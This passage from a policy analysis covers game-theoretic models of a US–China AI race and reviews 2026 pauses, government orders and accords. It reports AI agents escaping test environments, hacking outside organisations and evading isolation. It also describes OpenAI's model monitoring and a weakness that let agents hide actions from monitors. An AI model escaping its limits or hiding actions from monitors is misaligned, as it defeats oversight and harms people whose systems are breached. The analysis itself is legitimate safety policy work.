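This can sustain cooperation even in the prisoner's dilemma. In the first table, a country that suddenly races gains 2 if AGI arrives before its rival responds, and loses 1 from the danger either way. If racing and cooperating bring the same profits in the meantime, cheating is worthwhile only if AGI has more than a 50% chance of arriving within one round, the time the rival needs to notice and respond. Cooperation is therefore easier while AGI looks distant and detection is quick. It gets harder as AGI approaches, or if racing brings large profits in the meantime.

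In this model, the cooperative choice is careful development, and one country is certain to build AGI eventually. The model covers only a slowdown, so it can't show whether a permanent halt would hold. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that shared catastrophic risks could create conditions for cooperation.

### When one country is ahead

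In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a race in which one country can lead and a pause by the likely winner reduces the danger. They assume that the winner has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it raced and no chance if it paused. They measure the harm from losing control against the benefit of winning safely, which they set at 1.

The table applies their formulas to a contest in which the winner takes everything and the stronger country can be fairly confident of winning.

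| Cost of losing control | Evenly matched countries | Leader with an 88% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.4 | Both race | Both race |
| 1.4 to 1.6 | Both race | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 1.6 to 3.6 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 3.6 to 8.9 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | Both pause |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause | Both pause |

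A leader has less to gain from cutting corners, so it will pause at a lower level of danger than its rival. The follower may use that pause to overtake, as American critics of a unilateral pause fear China would. But if the danger is high enough, a clear lead makes a joint pause easier, because the leader will stop even if it doesn't trust the follower.

Roussel and colleagues find that a pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller and when there is more uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. They also think governments increasingly see AI as dangerous, citing open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several countries founded in 2023 and 2024. These are weak evidence of how Washington or Beijing sees AI today. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and the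 paper has not been peer reviewed.

Models like these can show which conditions matter, such as the perceived danger, the size of the prize and the time needed to detect cheating. They can also show that racing isn't always in a country's interest. They can't predict what governments will do, because the results depend on beliefs and preferences that the modeller has to assume. A government also doesn't have a single set of preferences. Roussel and colleagues note that an American president's party is also competing to stay in power, which can conflict with the country's long-term interest.

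### How far behind the followers are

The lead is easier to measure than a government's beliefs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index of general capability. On this index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months.

Other comparisons use open-weight models, many of which are Chinese. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the best of them, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in hacking. NDTV reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a slightly smaller gap for two Chinese models, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025.

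| Comparison | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, general capability (Epoch AI) | 2023 to at least December 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Best open-weight and best closed models, general capability (Epoch AI) | From January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and closed frontier models (AI Security Institute, reported by NDTV) | 2026 | 4–7 months |

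These figures don't show a steady trend. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put open-weight models only three months behind, so on that measure the gap has grown slightly. All the figures compare released models, and companies in either country may have better unreleased ones. Developers can also tune a model to do well on public tests, in which case the real gap is larger than it looks.

### Slowing down alone

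If American companies all dropped to half speed while Chinese companies continued at full speed, the American lead would shrink by half a month every month. A 7-month lead would be gone in 14 months, and a 4-month lead in 8.

| American speed | A 4-month lead lasts | A 7-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 4 months | 7 months |
| Half | 8 months | 14 months |
| Three-quarters | 16 months | 28 months |
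| Nine-tenths | 40 months | 70 months |

Slowing down can last longer than a full stop but doesn't gain more time in total. At half speed for 14 months, the Americans do 7 months of development and gain 7 extra months for safety work, the same as if they stopped for 7 months. On this arithmetic, a country can delay by exactly as much as its lead. Amodei hopes for one or two extra years, which is more than any of the average gaps measured so far. A six-week delay like Anthropic's would use up about a fifth of a 7-month lead if every American company joined in.

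### When the follower learns from the leader

This arithmetic holds only if Chinese companies would progress just as fast after American ones slowed down, which is doubtful. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Companies with so much less compute may be staying close partly by learning from the leader, through published research or the distillation that American agencies complain about.

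Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out what follows if they are. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, divides the follower's progress into its own research and what it picks up from the leader, which he calls diffusion. A follower that is far behind has a lot to learn, so diffusion is fast. As it catches up, it has less to learn and must rely on its own research. If the leader halts, then at constant research speeds:

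catch-up time = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

Here *G* is the gap in capability, *a* is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month. The table applies the formula to followers that had been keeping pace with the leader.

| Share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion | A 4-month lead lasts if the leader halts | A 7-month lead lasts if the leader halts | If the leader goes to half speed instead |
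|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 7 months | The follower overtakes after 8 or 14 months |
| Half | 5.5 months | 9.7 months | The follower gets ever closer but never overtakes |
| 80% | 8 months | 14 months | The gap settles at about 38% of its original size |

The case for slowing alone depends heavily on diffusion, the spread of advances from the leader to its followers. If followers get most of their progress this way, a leader moving at half speed could stay ahead indefinitely, though it would have a smaller margin if it later had to stop.

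Nobody has directly measured the share of a follower's progress that comes from diffusion. In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader halted. He calculates that 81% of the follower's initial progress must then come from diffusion. The 12 months is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, so the 81% is no better supported than that judgement.

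A leader could also lengthen its lead by sharing less. In Gan's example, halving diffusion adds 2.9 months to the time the follower needs to catch up. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as chip controls might do, adds 1.3 months.

A leader that slows down alone can still raise the overall risk of catastrophe if it slows at the wrong time. Gan tests a rule that slows the leader whenever its monthly risk of catastrophe gets too high. The rule lowers the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65%. But it slows the leader mostly near the end, when the leader's AI is very capable, and the follower catches up having done less safety research. The chance that one of the two causes a catastrophe rises from 80% to 97%.

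### An agreement with a clock

Gan then asks how long a joint pause could last, referring to Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project. In Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause frontier development in 2035 with AI at the level of the best human experts, and restart in 2040. Both countries would declare their compute and accept inspectors.

In his model the two countries agree to pause and pay for monitoring, and each can then secretly resume development. Without monitoring they face a prisoner's dilemma. A country gets 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other cheats. If monitors catch the cheat in time, the other country restarts and both end up with 1.0. The argument then has four steps:

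1. Cheating doesn't pay if the chance of being caught in time is at least 32%, because a 32% chance of 1.0 and a 68% chance of 3.2 average about 2.5.
2. Each country gains 1.5 from the agreement compared with racing, so it won't spend more than 1.5 on monitoring.
3. At the price Gan assumes, 1.5 buys enough monitoring to reach a 32% chance of detection in 6.89 months.
4. The agreement can therefore hold only while a cheat would need at least 6.89 months to catch up with the paused leader.

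A follower that cheated at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up. But both countries keep adding chips, and Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. A follower that waits before cheating has more chips to use, so it catches up faster even though the gap hasn't changed.

| Month of the pause | Time a cheating follower needs to catch up | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring costs | Better than racing (1.0)? |
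|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 | No |

The catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitors could still deter cheating, but neither country would consider the monitoring worthwhile.

The leader might cheat too. Gan assumes that the follower always has 12 months to catch it. The next table shows how the last month of a workable agreement shifts when he changes this and other assumptions.

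| Assumption changed | Last month |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, after which the model no longer applies |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never workable |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The 12 months for catching the leader also shrink as compute grows | 12.4 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never workable |
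| Inspectors verify that both do the same safety research | 25.5 |

Month 18.9 is not a forecast, because it depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. Gan made up that cost, as well as the values that the two governments put on winning and survival. His example also starts its pause earlier than Plan A would, at the point when AI can automate machine-learning engineering. Even when monitoring works as planned, a cheat has up to a 68% chance of getting away with it. A minister who thought one successful breakout would be a disaster would want far more monitoring than the model requires.

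The result also depends on whether briefly overtaking the leader is enough to win. In Gan's example, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule after three years and still reaches the most advanced level first. If only that final level matters, this follower gains no decisive advantage by cheating.

When Gan assumes an 80% chance of catastrophe from racing, the agreement is workable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before then, a country that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart isn't credible. Safety research during the pause eventually makes the threat credible. In the simple stag hunt, by contrast, more danger always makes cooperation easier.

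If compute keeps growing while monitoring costs and the governments' priorities stay the same, any agreement to halt AI development with no fixed end eventually becomes unworkable. Negotiators could delay that point by limiting the production of new chips as well as their use. They could also make monitoring cheaper, which is partly an engineering problem.

### Restraint by threat

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to restrain each other by threatening sabotage, without needing a treaty. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and model it on nuclear deterrence, in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return. They think AI powers are already in roughly this position.

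Applied to the games above, the threat makes racing less attractive. In the first table, racing against a restrained rival yields 7 and restraint yields 6. If a racing country had a one in five chance of losing its project and ending up with 2, racing would yield 6 on average, the same as restraint. Any higher chance would make restraint the better choice.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect this standoff to delay superintelligence, though not for decades. They reject a voluntary moratorium but predict that fear will force something close to a pause at the highest level of capability.

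For the scheme to work, intelligence agencies would have to find a rival's most advanced projects, judge how close each was to a dangerous threshold, and distinguish a bid for dominance from a data centre that serves ordinary customers. They would have to do this early enough for their government to act, and the rival would have to believe that they could. Hendrycks and colleagues think spying on most AI companies is easy. They also want states to use the threat to obtain inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site complies.

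Each government would also need to know in advance what would provoke an attack and how far the attack might go. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI progress is gradual, so two agencies could easily disagree about whether a project had crossed the threshold. A government might act too late if the threshold is too high, or attack a nuclear power's harmless project if it is too low.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers, describes several problems that apply to the scheme. Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe about AI, so the fear that a rival is near a decisive breakthrough could provoke an attack even if the breakthrough is impossible. A state might also be unable to tell who had secretly sabotaged its project, and then it couldn't credibly threaten to retaliate. Sarah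 Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long period in which nobody knows how advanced the others are. A standoff that postponed superintelligence could prolong that period.

James Fearon doubts that AGI would let any country escape nuclear retaliation, since a rival could use decoys and deliver its weapons in other ways. If he is right, falling behind in AI is less disastrous than Hendrycks and colleagues suppose, and states have less reason to race or to attack each other's projects.

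Katzke and Futerman, much like Hendrycks and colleagues, assume that states would see a rival's superintelligence project as a threat to their own existence. They expect such a project to lead to war between great powers, and see that as a reason for both sides to agree not to race.

Hendrycks and colleagues object to a moratorium partly because states couldn't verify it. But an agency that could identify a rival's dangerous projects reliably enough to justify an attack would already have much of the information needed to police a treaty. Threatening an attack does have advantages over a treaty, since it doesn't need the rival's consent and agencies would only have to detect projects large enough to win dominance. Under a treaty with a low limit on training, they would also have to detect small ones. If agencies can detect only the large projects, they could still support a treaty with a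 higher limit.

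## What happened when AI was slowed or steered in 2026

Models of rivalry rely on guesses about how companies and governments would behave. In 2026, some companies and governments slowed AI development, restricted it or tried to steer it, often after AI agents had broken into other people's computers. Most of these measures were small, and outsiders can properly check few of them. They still give some evidence about who can act, under what authority and for how long, and what rivals do in the meantime.

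### Companies that paused their own work

OpenAI first paused in the summer, after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had escaped from a test environment and also hacked four other services. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, a model it hadn't yet released, might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the company's own account of what it did. OpenAI immediately stopped frontier models on its research computers from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then decided task by task what could safely resume. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. The largest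 planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Smaller training runs and product work continued throughout, so this was a slowdown that included a pause. OpenAI released Astra in early September.

In a similar case, Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests. It paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities.

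OpenAI's second pause, which followed a research model's escape onto the internet, lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October. According to The Tribune, AI agents testing the company's defences found ways to escape their restricted environments, move between systems, reach the internet and communicate across barriers meant to keep them apart.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. The company can still use a shelved model internally and learn from it when building the next one.

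Anthropic's latest delay is different because Amodei says no incident prompted it. The company moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its security and alignment work by then. It has also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it gets better at spotting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security, and Anthropic plans to add more than 100 others. Diario TI reports that Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic could drop them at any time.

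### What the pauses changed

The clearest results are in computer security. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. OpenAI's agents found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software uses. Attackers could have used the flaw to run their own code on other people's systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Brotli's developers have since released corrected versions, so the pause also helped people who have never used ChatGPT.

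OpenAI also changed how it monitors its models. Automated detectors now inspect a model's internal activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to more thorough systems. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the most serious kind of alert is false, they are supposed to stop the work. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. Because the extra computing power is needed for as long as the monitoring continues, it may slow development more over a year than the two-week pause did.

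Outsiders have confirmed little of this. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported in October that a pilot review had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the repairs. There is even less evidence on whether the models became less likely to try to break out, which was the original problem.

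It is also unclear how much the pauses slowed OpenAI. The company wrote in August of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and on 30 November it said the September pause had come at a real competitive cost, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). It gave no figures either time. The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. If every American company had stopped completely for that long, the stop would have used up about 12% of a 7-month lead over China. Only part of one company's work stopped, so the effect on the lead must have been smaller.

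Pausing in September may also have been easier for OpenAI than pausing at another time. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan earlier that month because of heavy demand for Astra. A company short of computing power can use some of the chips it frees from training to serve customers.

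### Whether rivals carried on

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and says the last one leads a ranking of coding agents. It evidently wasn't holding back releases. But it had probably done much of the training earlier, and Anthropic didn't announce its delay until 30 November.

In the stag hunt, each side holds back because it expects the other to do the same, but a company can't respond to restraint it hasn't heard about. OpenAI published its account of the August pause on 18 August, after the two weeks were over. Anthropic announced its delay as the month it had originally planned for pretraining was ending. These cases therefore provide very little evidence of how rivals would respond to a public offer.

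Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised a joint voluntary pause at a staff meeting in September, though Siddiqui thought rivals might find it hard to agree on one. OpenAI wrote in November that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, which suggests that the companies had not arranged a pause.

The restart was also slow to become public. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after a pause of only 11 days, but didn't announce this until 23 October, so anyone relying on its announcements could have thought for three weeks that it was still paused. A rival government would want a much faster source of information before it slowed its own companies in return.

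### How much a waiting period adds

Anthropic has also adopted a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it won't use the model for research on making future models more capable, though safety researchers can use it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the period could get longer. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors, and to give people time to study each model before it helps make the next one.

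Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks 14 days is hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. He thinks the driver has to stop, and that Amodei's proposal amounts to slowing to about 85 km/h.

Häggström supposes, for the sake of argument, that after self-improvement takes off, Anthropic would need six more generations of models to reach the level he fears. Anthropic's rule would then add at most six 14-day waits, or 84 days. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require would add 360 to 540 days, roughly the one or two extra years Amodei hopes for. Both figures are upper limits, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

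So Häggström's criticism is strong against what Anthropic does now but weaker against the law Amodei proposes. Amodei calls even the six-week delay "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

### The June order

The US government made the year's most abrupt intervention. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its strongest models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to make sure it complied, and announced this the same day, though CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the government hadn't ordered a general shutdown.

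The government used export control law, which restricts transfers of sensitive technology and can count giving a foreigner access to it as an export, even inside the country. Officials therefore didn't need a new law to cut customers off from a leading AI model within hours. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the rules could also apply to a company whose software automatically sends requests to a restricted model.

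In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed officials had learned that Fable's safeguards could be bypassed, mostly by asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. It said other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, and the government may have known more than it told the company.

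The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). It is unclear from his statement whether the model had become harder to misuse. Rivals kept operating, though DW reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

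The order was meant to control who could use the models, and it left Anthropic free to train new ones, though it may have slowed research a little by taking the models away from staff. Anthropic argued that if officials applied the same standard to everyone, they would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by frontier companies. This complaint also implies that the government could stop American releases if it chose to. Stopping training would take more than export controls, which target transfers to foreigners rather than what a company does with its own computers.

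The episode also raises doubts about testing as a safeguard. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's defences. Either the testers missed something serious, or the government withdrew a widely used product over something minor. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

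Companies were unsure what the rules were. In June, President Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary system for examining frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In August the White House met the largest companies to clear up the confusion. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the government kept the resulting rules secret and that smaller AI companies were unhappy about it.

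### Chips and electricity

American controls on exports of advanced chips to China began in 2022 and have lasted much longer than any of these measures. Successive administrations have loosened some parts and tightened others, but the controls show that a government can maintain a restriction on AI for years despite strong commercial pressure.

The controls' effect on China is hard to measure because nobody can observe how fast it would have moved without them. Chinese models still trail American ones by several months, which fits the Dutch services' view that the controls hold China back, but the models might have trailed anyway. The controls have probably slowed China somewhat but clearly haven't stopped it.

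Texas instead paused grid approvals for data centres. Like the moratorium that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed, the pause can delay the growth of computing power but leaves existing data centres running. Companies can also look for sites in other states or generate their own power. The pause shows that a single American state can obstruct one of the inputs to AI without any agreement with China. It is poor evidence about a halt, because a state can have many reasons to limit the load on its grid unrelated to the dangers of AI.

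### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement on frontier AI. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* describes the four layers of checks the companies promised. Each company will monitor what its models can do and whether they try to hack other systems. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess it, and a committee of independent directors will oversee the other three layers.

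The accord doesn't require any company to slow down. It is the kind of shaping that Upadhyaya recommends, except that the companies carry it out themselves. Trump called it "morally binding", but National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that it isn't legally binding, no federal agency supervises it, and companies that break it face no penalties under it. The accord also doesn't specify what the auditors must test or who they will be.

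Its defenders think the basic design is sound. National Law Review notes that banks and hospitals already rely on independent audits, on the principle that managers shouldn't be the only judges of their own controls. AI companies also know things about their systems that regulators don't, and detailed technical rules could soon become outdated. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued at the White House that the public needs confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

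In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves questions unanswered. He also suggests that it may have more force than it seems to, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act against a company that broke its public promises. This is plausible, since American law already forbids companies to deceive consumers, and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the FTC has opened an investigation of leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. Enforcement would work best against precise promises, because a company could claim to have kept a vague promise of "robust" controls whatever it did.

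Avani Desai, who runs the cybersecurity assessment firm Schellman, thinks the accord has a giant loophole. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI audits, so she would profit from stricter requirements for auditors. Her question is still a good one because each company can choose its own auditor, and an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient.

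Other critics worry about competition. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, says that under Amodei's proposed law the largest companies would write rules that kept others out. His complaint also fits the accord, whose signatories will meet regularly to set safety standards. Baker Botts reports a different concern, that the promised controls don't appear to apply to the rest of the industry. A small company that built a dangerous model would not have promised to follow them.

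Amodei signed the accord, but he doesn't think self-regulation is enough, because a single company that fails to comply could endanger the public. The signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn the measures into law over time.

The accord is too new to have produced results. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that members of Clayton's Super Intelligence Force met the companies on 3 December and agreed on dates. The companies are to have an internal team and an outside auditor by 31 December, and minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have their board committees review compliance by 31 January. An auditor hired at the end of December would have a month before then to examine very complicated software against standards that might have only just been written. The first reviews are therefore likely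 to show whether the companies have set up the right committees rather than whether their models are under control.

### European law and British tests

The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Its AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test models, fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, and order it to withdraw a model from the European market. The strictest duties generally apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the same level at which Sanders and Casar's bill would pause development.

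These powers are only a few months old, and the Commission will need time to investigate and prove a violation. The law also mainly covers models that companies offer in Europe, a gap that became more important in 2026 because the models that caused the most alarm at OpenAI were ones it was still developing. Amodei wants American law to require risk assessments whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, which would partly fill the same gap in the United States.

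Britain relies on expertise more than on legal powers. The AI Security Institute, which employs over a hundred technical specialists, tests new models by agreement with their developers. Developers have reason to agree because the testers may find flaws before criminals do, but a developer that disliked the results could release its model anyway.

In October, Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, used the history of factory regulation to argue that governments need skilled institutions as well as laws. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said that Parliament's early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them. In 1833 it created an inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Britain has the opposite problem with AI, because it already has the inspectors but hasn't given them a law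 to enforce.

Narayan also said, "I won't promise that we can stop change." He was talking mainly about jobs and AI's effects on ordinary people, so the remark isn't a judgement about whether a halt is feasible, though it could easily be quoted as one.

### Talks between governments

On 25 September, after Trump's summit with President Xi, the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a continuing dialogue between the two countries. Washington calls this dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Their next exchange was due by November.

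An incident channel could be useful in a year like 2026. If a swarm of American agents accidentally broke into a Chinese company, the US government could explain what had happened before Beijing took it for an attack. The channel might also be the kind of trust-building first step that Scher and colleagues suggest, if the two governments ever want an agreement on limits.

Other governments also emphasised safety without proposing to stop AI development. In November several of them endorsed a declaration in Paris, published by the Government of the Netherlands as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) and by the Prime Minister of Canada as *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The declaration's opening describes AI as an unprecedented source of progress and aims to lay foundations for its safe adoption. It adds that no state, company or international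 organisation can manage all the risks alone.

On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that he wanted the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, to agree a compact on AI while Britain chairs it in 2027. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), his principles include human control, transparency and independent verification of AI development. G20 leaders don't meet until November 2027, and he admitted that the world couldn't wait until then to act.

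Burnham based his warning on a letter from the AI Security Institute. Its experts believe, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The word "could" doesn't indicate how likely this is. They also wrote that no reliable evidence shows current safety methods will be good enough for much more capable systems. The institute was assessing the danger, not whether governments could slow AI down.

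The G20 has the right members for a serious agreement, since it includes the governments that host the leading AI companies. But it works by consensus, and its leaders' declarations aren't legally binding. Trump has said he wants no part of international AI regulation, so Burnham will probably get weaker commitments than his principles suggest unless the US position changes. Independent verification would be the most valuable thing to obtain, because both a slowdown and many ways of shaping AI development would need it.

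| Measure | Authority | How long | What rivals did | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summer pause | Company's own decision | 2 weeks; largest run held until 28 August | Anthropic also paused some training that summer | More monitoring; Astra released in September |
| OpenAI's September pause | Company's own decision | 11 days, ended 1 October | No known joint pause | Security flaws found and repaired; outsiders hadn't verified repairs |
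| Anthropic's delay of its next model | Company's own decision | At least 6 weeks from November | Google released new models that autumn | Not yet known |
| US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export control law | 18 days | Kept operating; OpenAI asked to limit GPT-5.6 | Both models offline for everyone; effect on safety unclear |
| US chip controls on China | Export control law | Since 2022 | Chinese companies continued with fewer chips | China probably slower, but not stopped |
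| White House accord | Voluntary promise | Since 29 September | Other companies not covered | First deadlines still to come |
| EU powers over general-purpose models | Binding law | Since 2 August | Same rules for all companies offering such models in the EU | Too early to judge |
| British model testing | Agreement with companies | Continuing | Several leading companies take part | Tests inform companies and ministers but can't block a release |
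| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Agreement between governments | Announced 25 September | Includes the main rival | No limits on development |
| G20 compact | Proposal | Planned for 2027 | Would include the main rival | No agreement yet |

### What none of these cases tested

Nobody attempted a halt in 2026. Sanders and Casar's bill stayed in committee, and neither the United States nor China proposed a joint halt to the other. The year's events, including the short pauses, therefore don't show whether a halt would work. OpenAI could stop for 11 days knowing that it would soon restart, keep its staff and go on selling its existing models. A company facing a permanent stop would have far more reason to go to court, lobby Congress or move abroad.

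The June order is a good counterexample to the claim that a government can't restrain its own companies, which is one version of the argument that nobody can stop AI. Anthropic strongly disagreed with the order but obeyed it the same day. Washington would need a new law to stop training, and it is unclear whether Congress would pass one, but there is little doubt that the government could enforce such a law against a handful of well-known companies with enormous data centres.

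The order also provides a little evidence against the shaping argument's assumption that blunt government action destroys later influence. Anthropic thought the order was neither fair nor transparent, but within four months Amodei had signed an accord with the president who issued it. He now asks Congress to give regulators power to block training as well as releases. Anthropic is only one company, though, and its views on safety are unusual, so its response is a poor guide to how others would react. A failed attempt at a halt would also probably anger the industry much more than the 18-day restriction did.

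The evidence for shaping is weaker than its supporters might like. Governments and companies agreed to shaping measures quickly, which shows that such measures are politically easier than a halt, but not that they make AI safer. The best evidence of improved safety so far comes from repairs that companies made after stopping some of their own work. People who prefer shaping because it is practical will probably be asked what it has achieved, and the first useful answers may come from the accord's audits or the European Commission's investigations in 2027.

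OpenAI has moved closer to accepting a halt in principle. Its November essay proposed limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, and these limits could rise as safety methods improved. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold, and development would stop there if nobody could. OpenAI favours setting the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, alongside other tests. It also says it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, and it wants the rules to bind its competitors, so it gives up nothing under the proposal until others agree.

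Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows. He and his colleagues want to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Under their plan, if China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing.

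The plan is risky, because China could use the talks to catch up, and a president might find it politically difficult to end the pause or might end it too late. But it would produce evidence of how a rival responds to restraint, which the company pauses couldn't. To get that evidence, a government would have to announce its pause in advance, say what it wanted in return, maintain the pause long enough for the rival to decide, and have some way to check what the rival did. OpenAI and Anthropic had no reason to do any of this, because they paused to repair their own systems.
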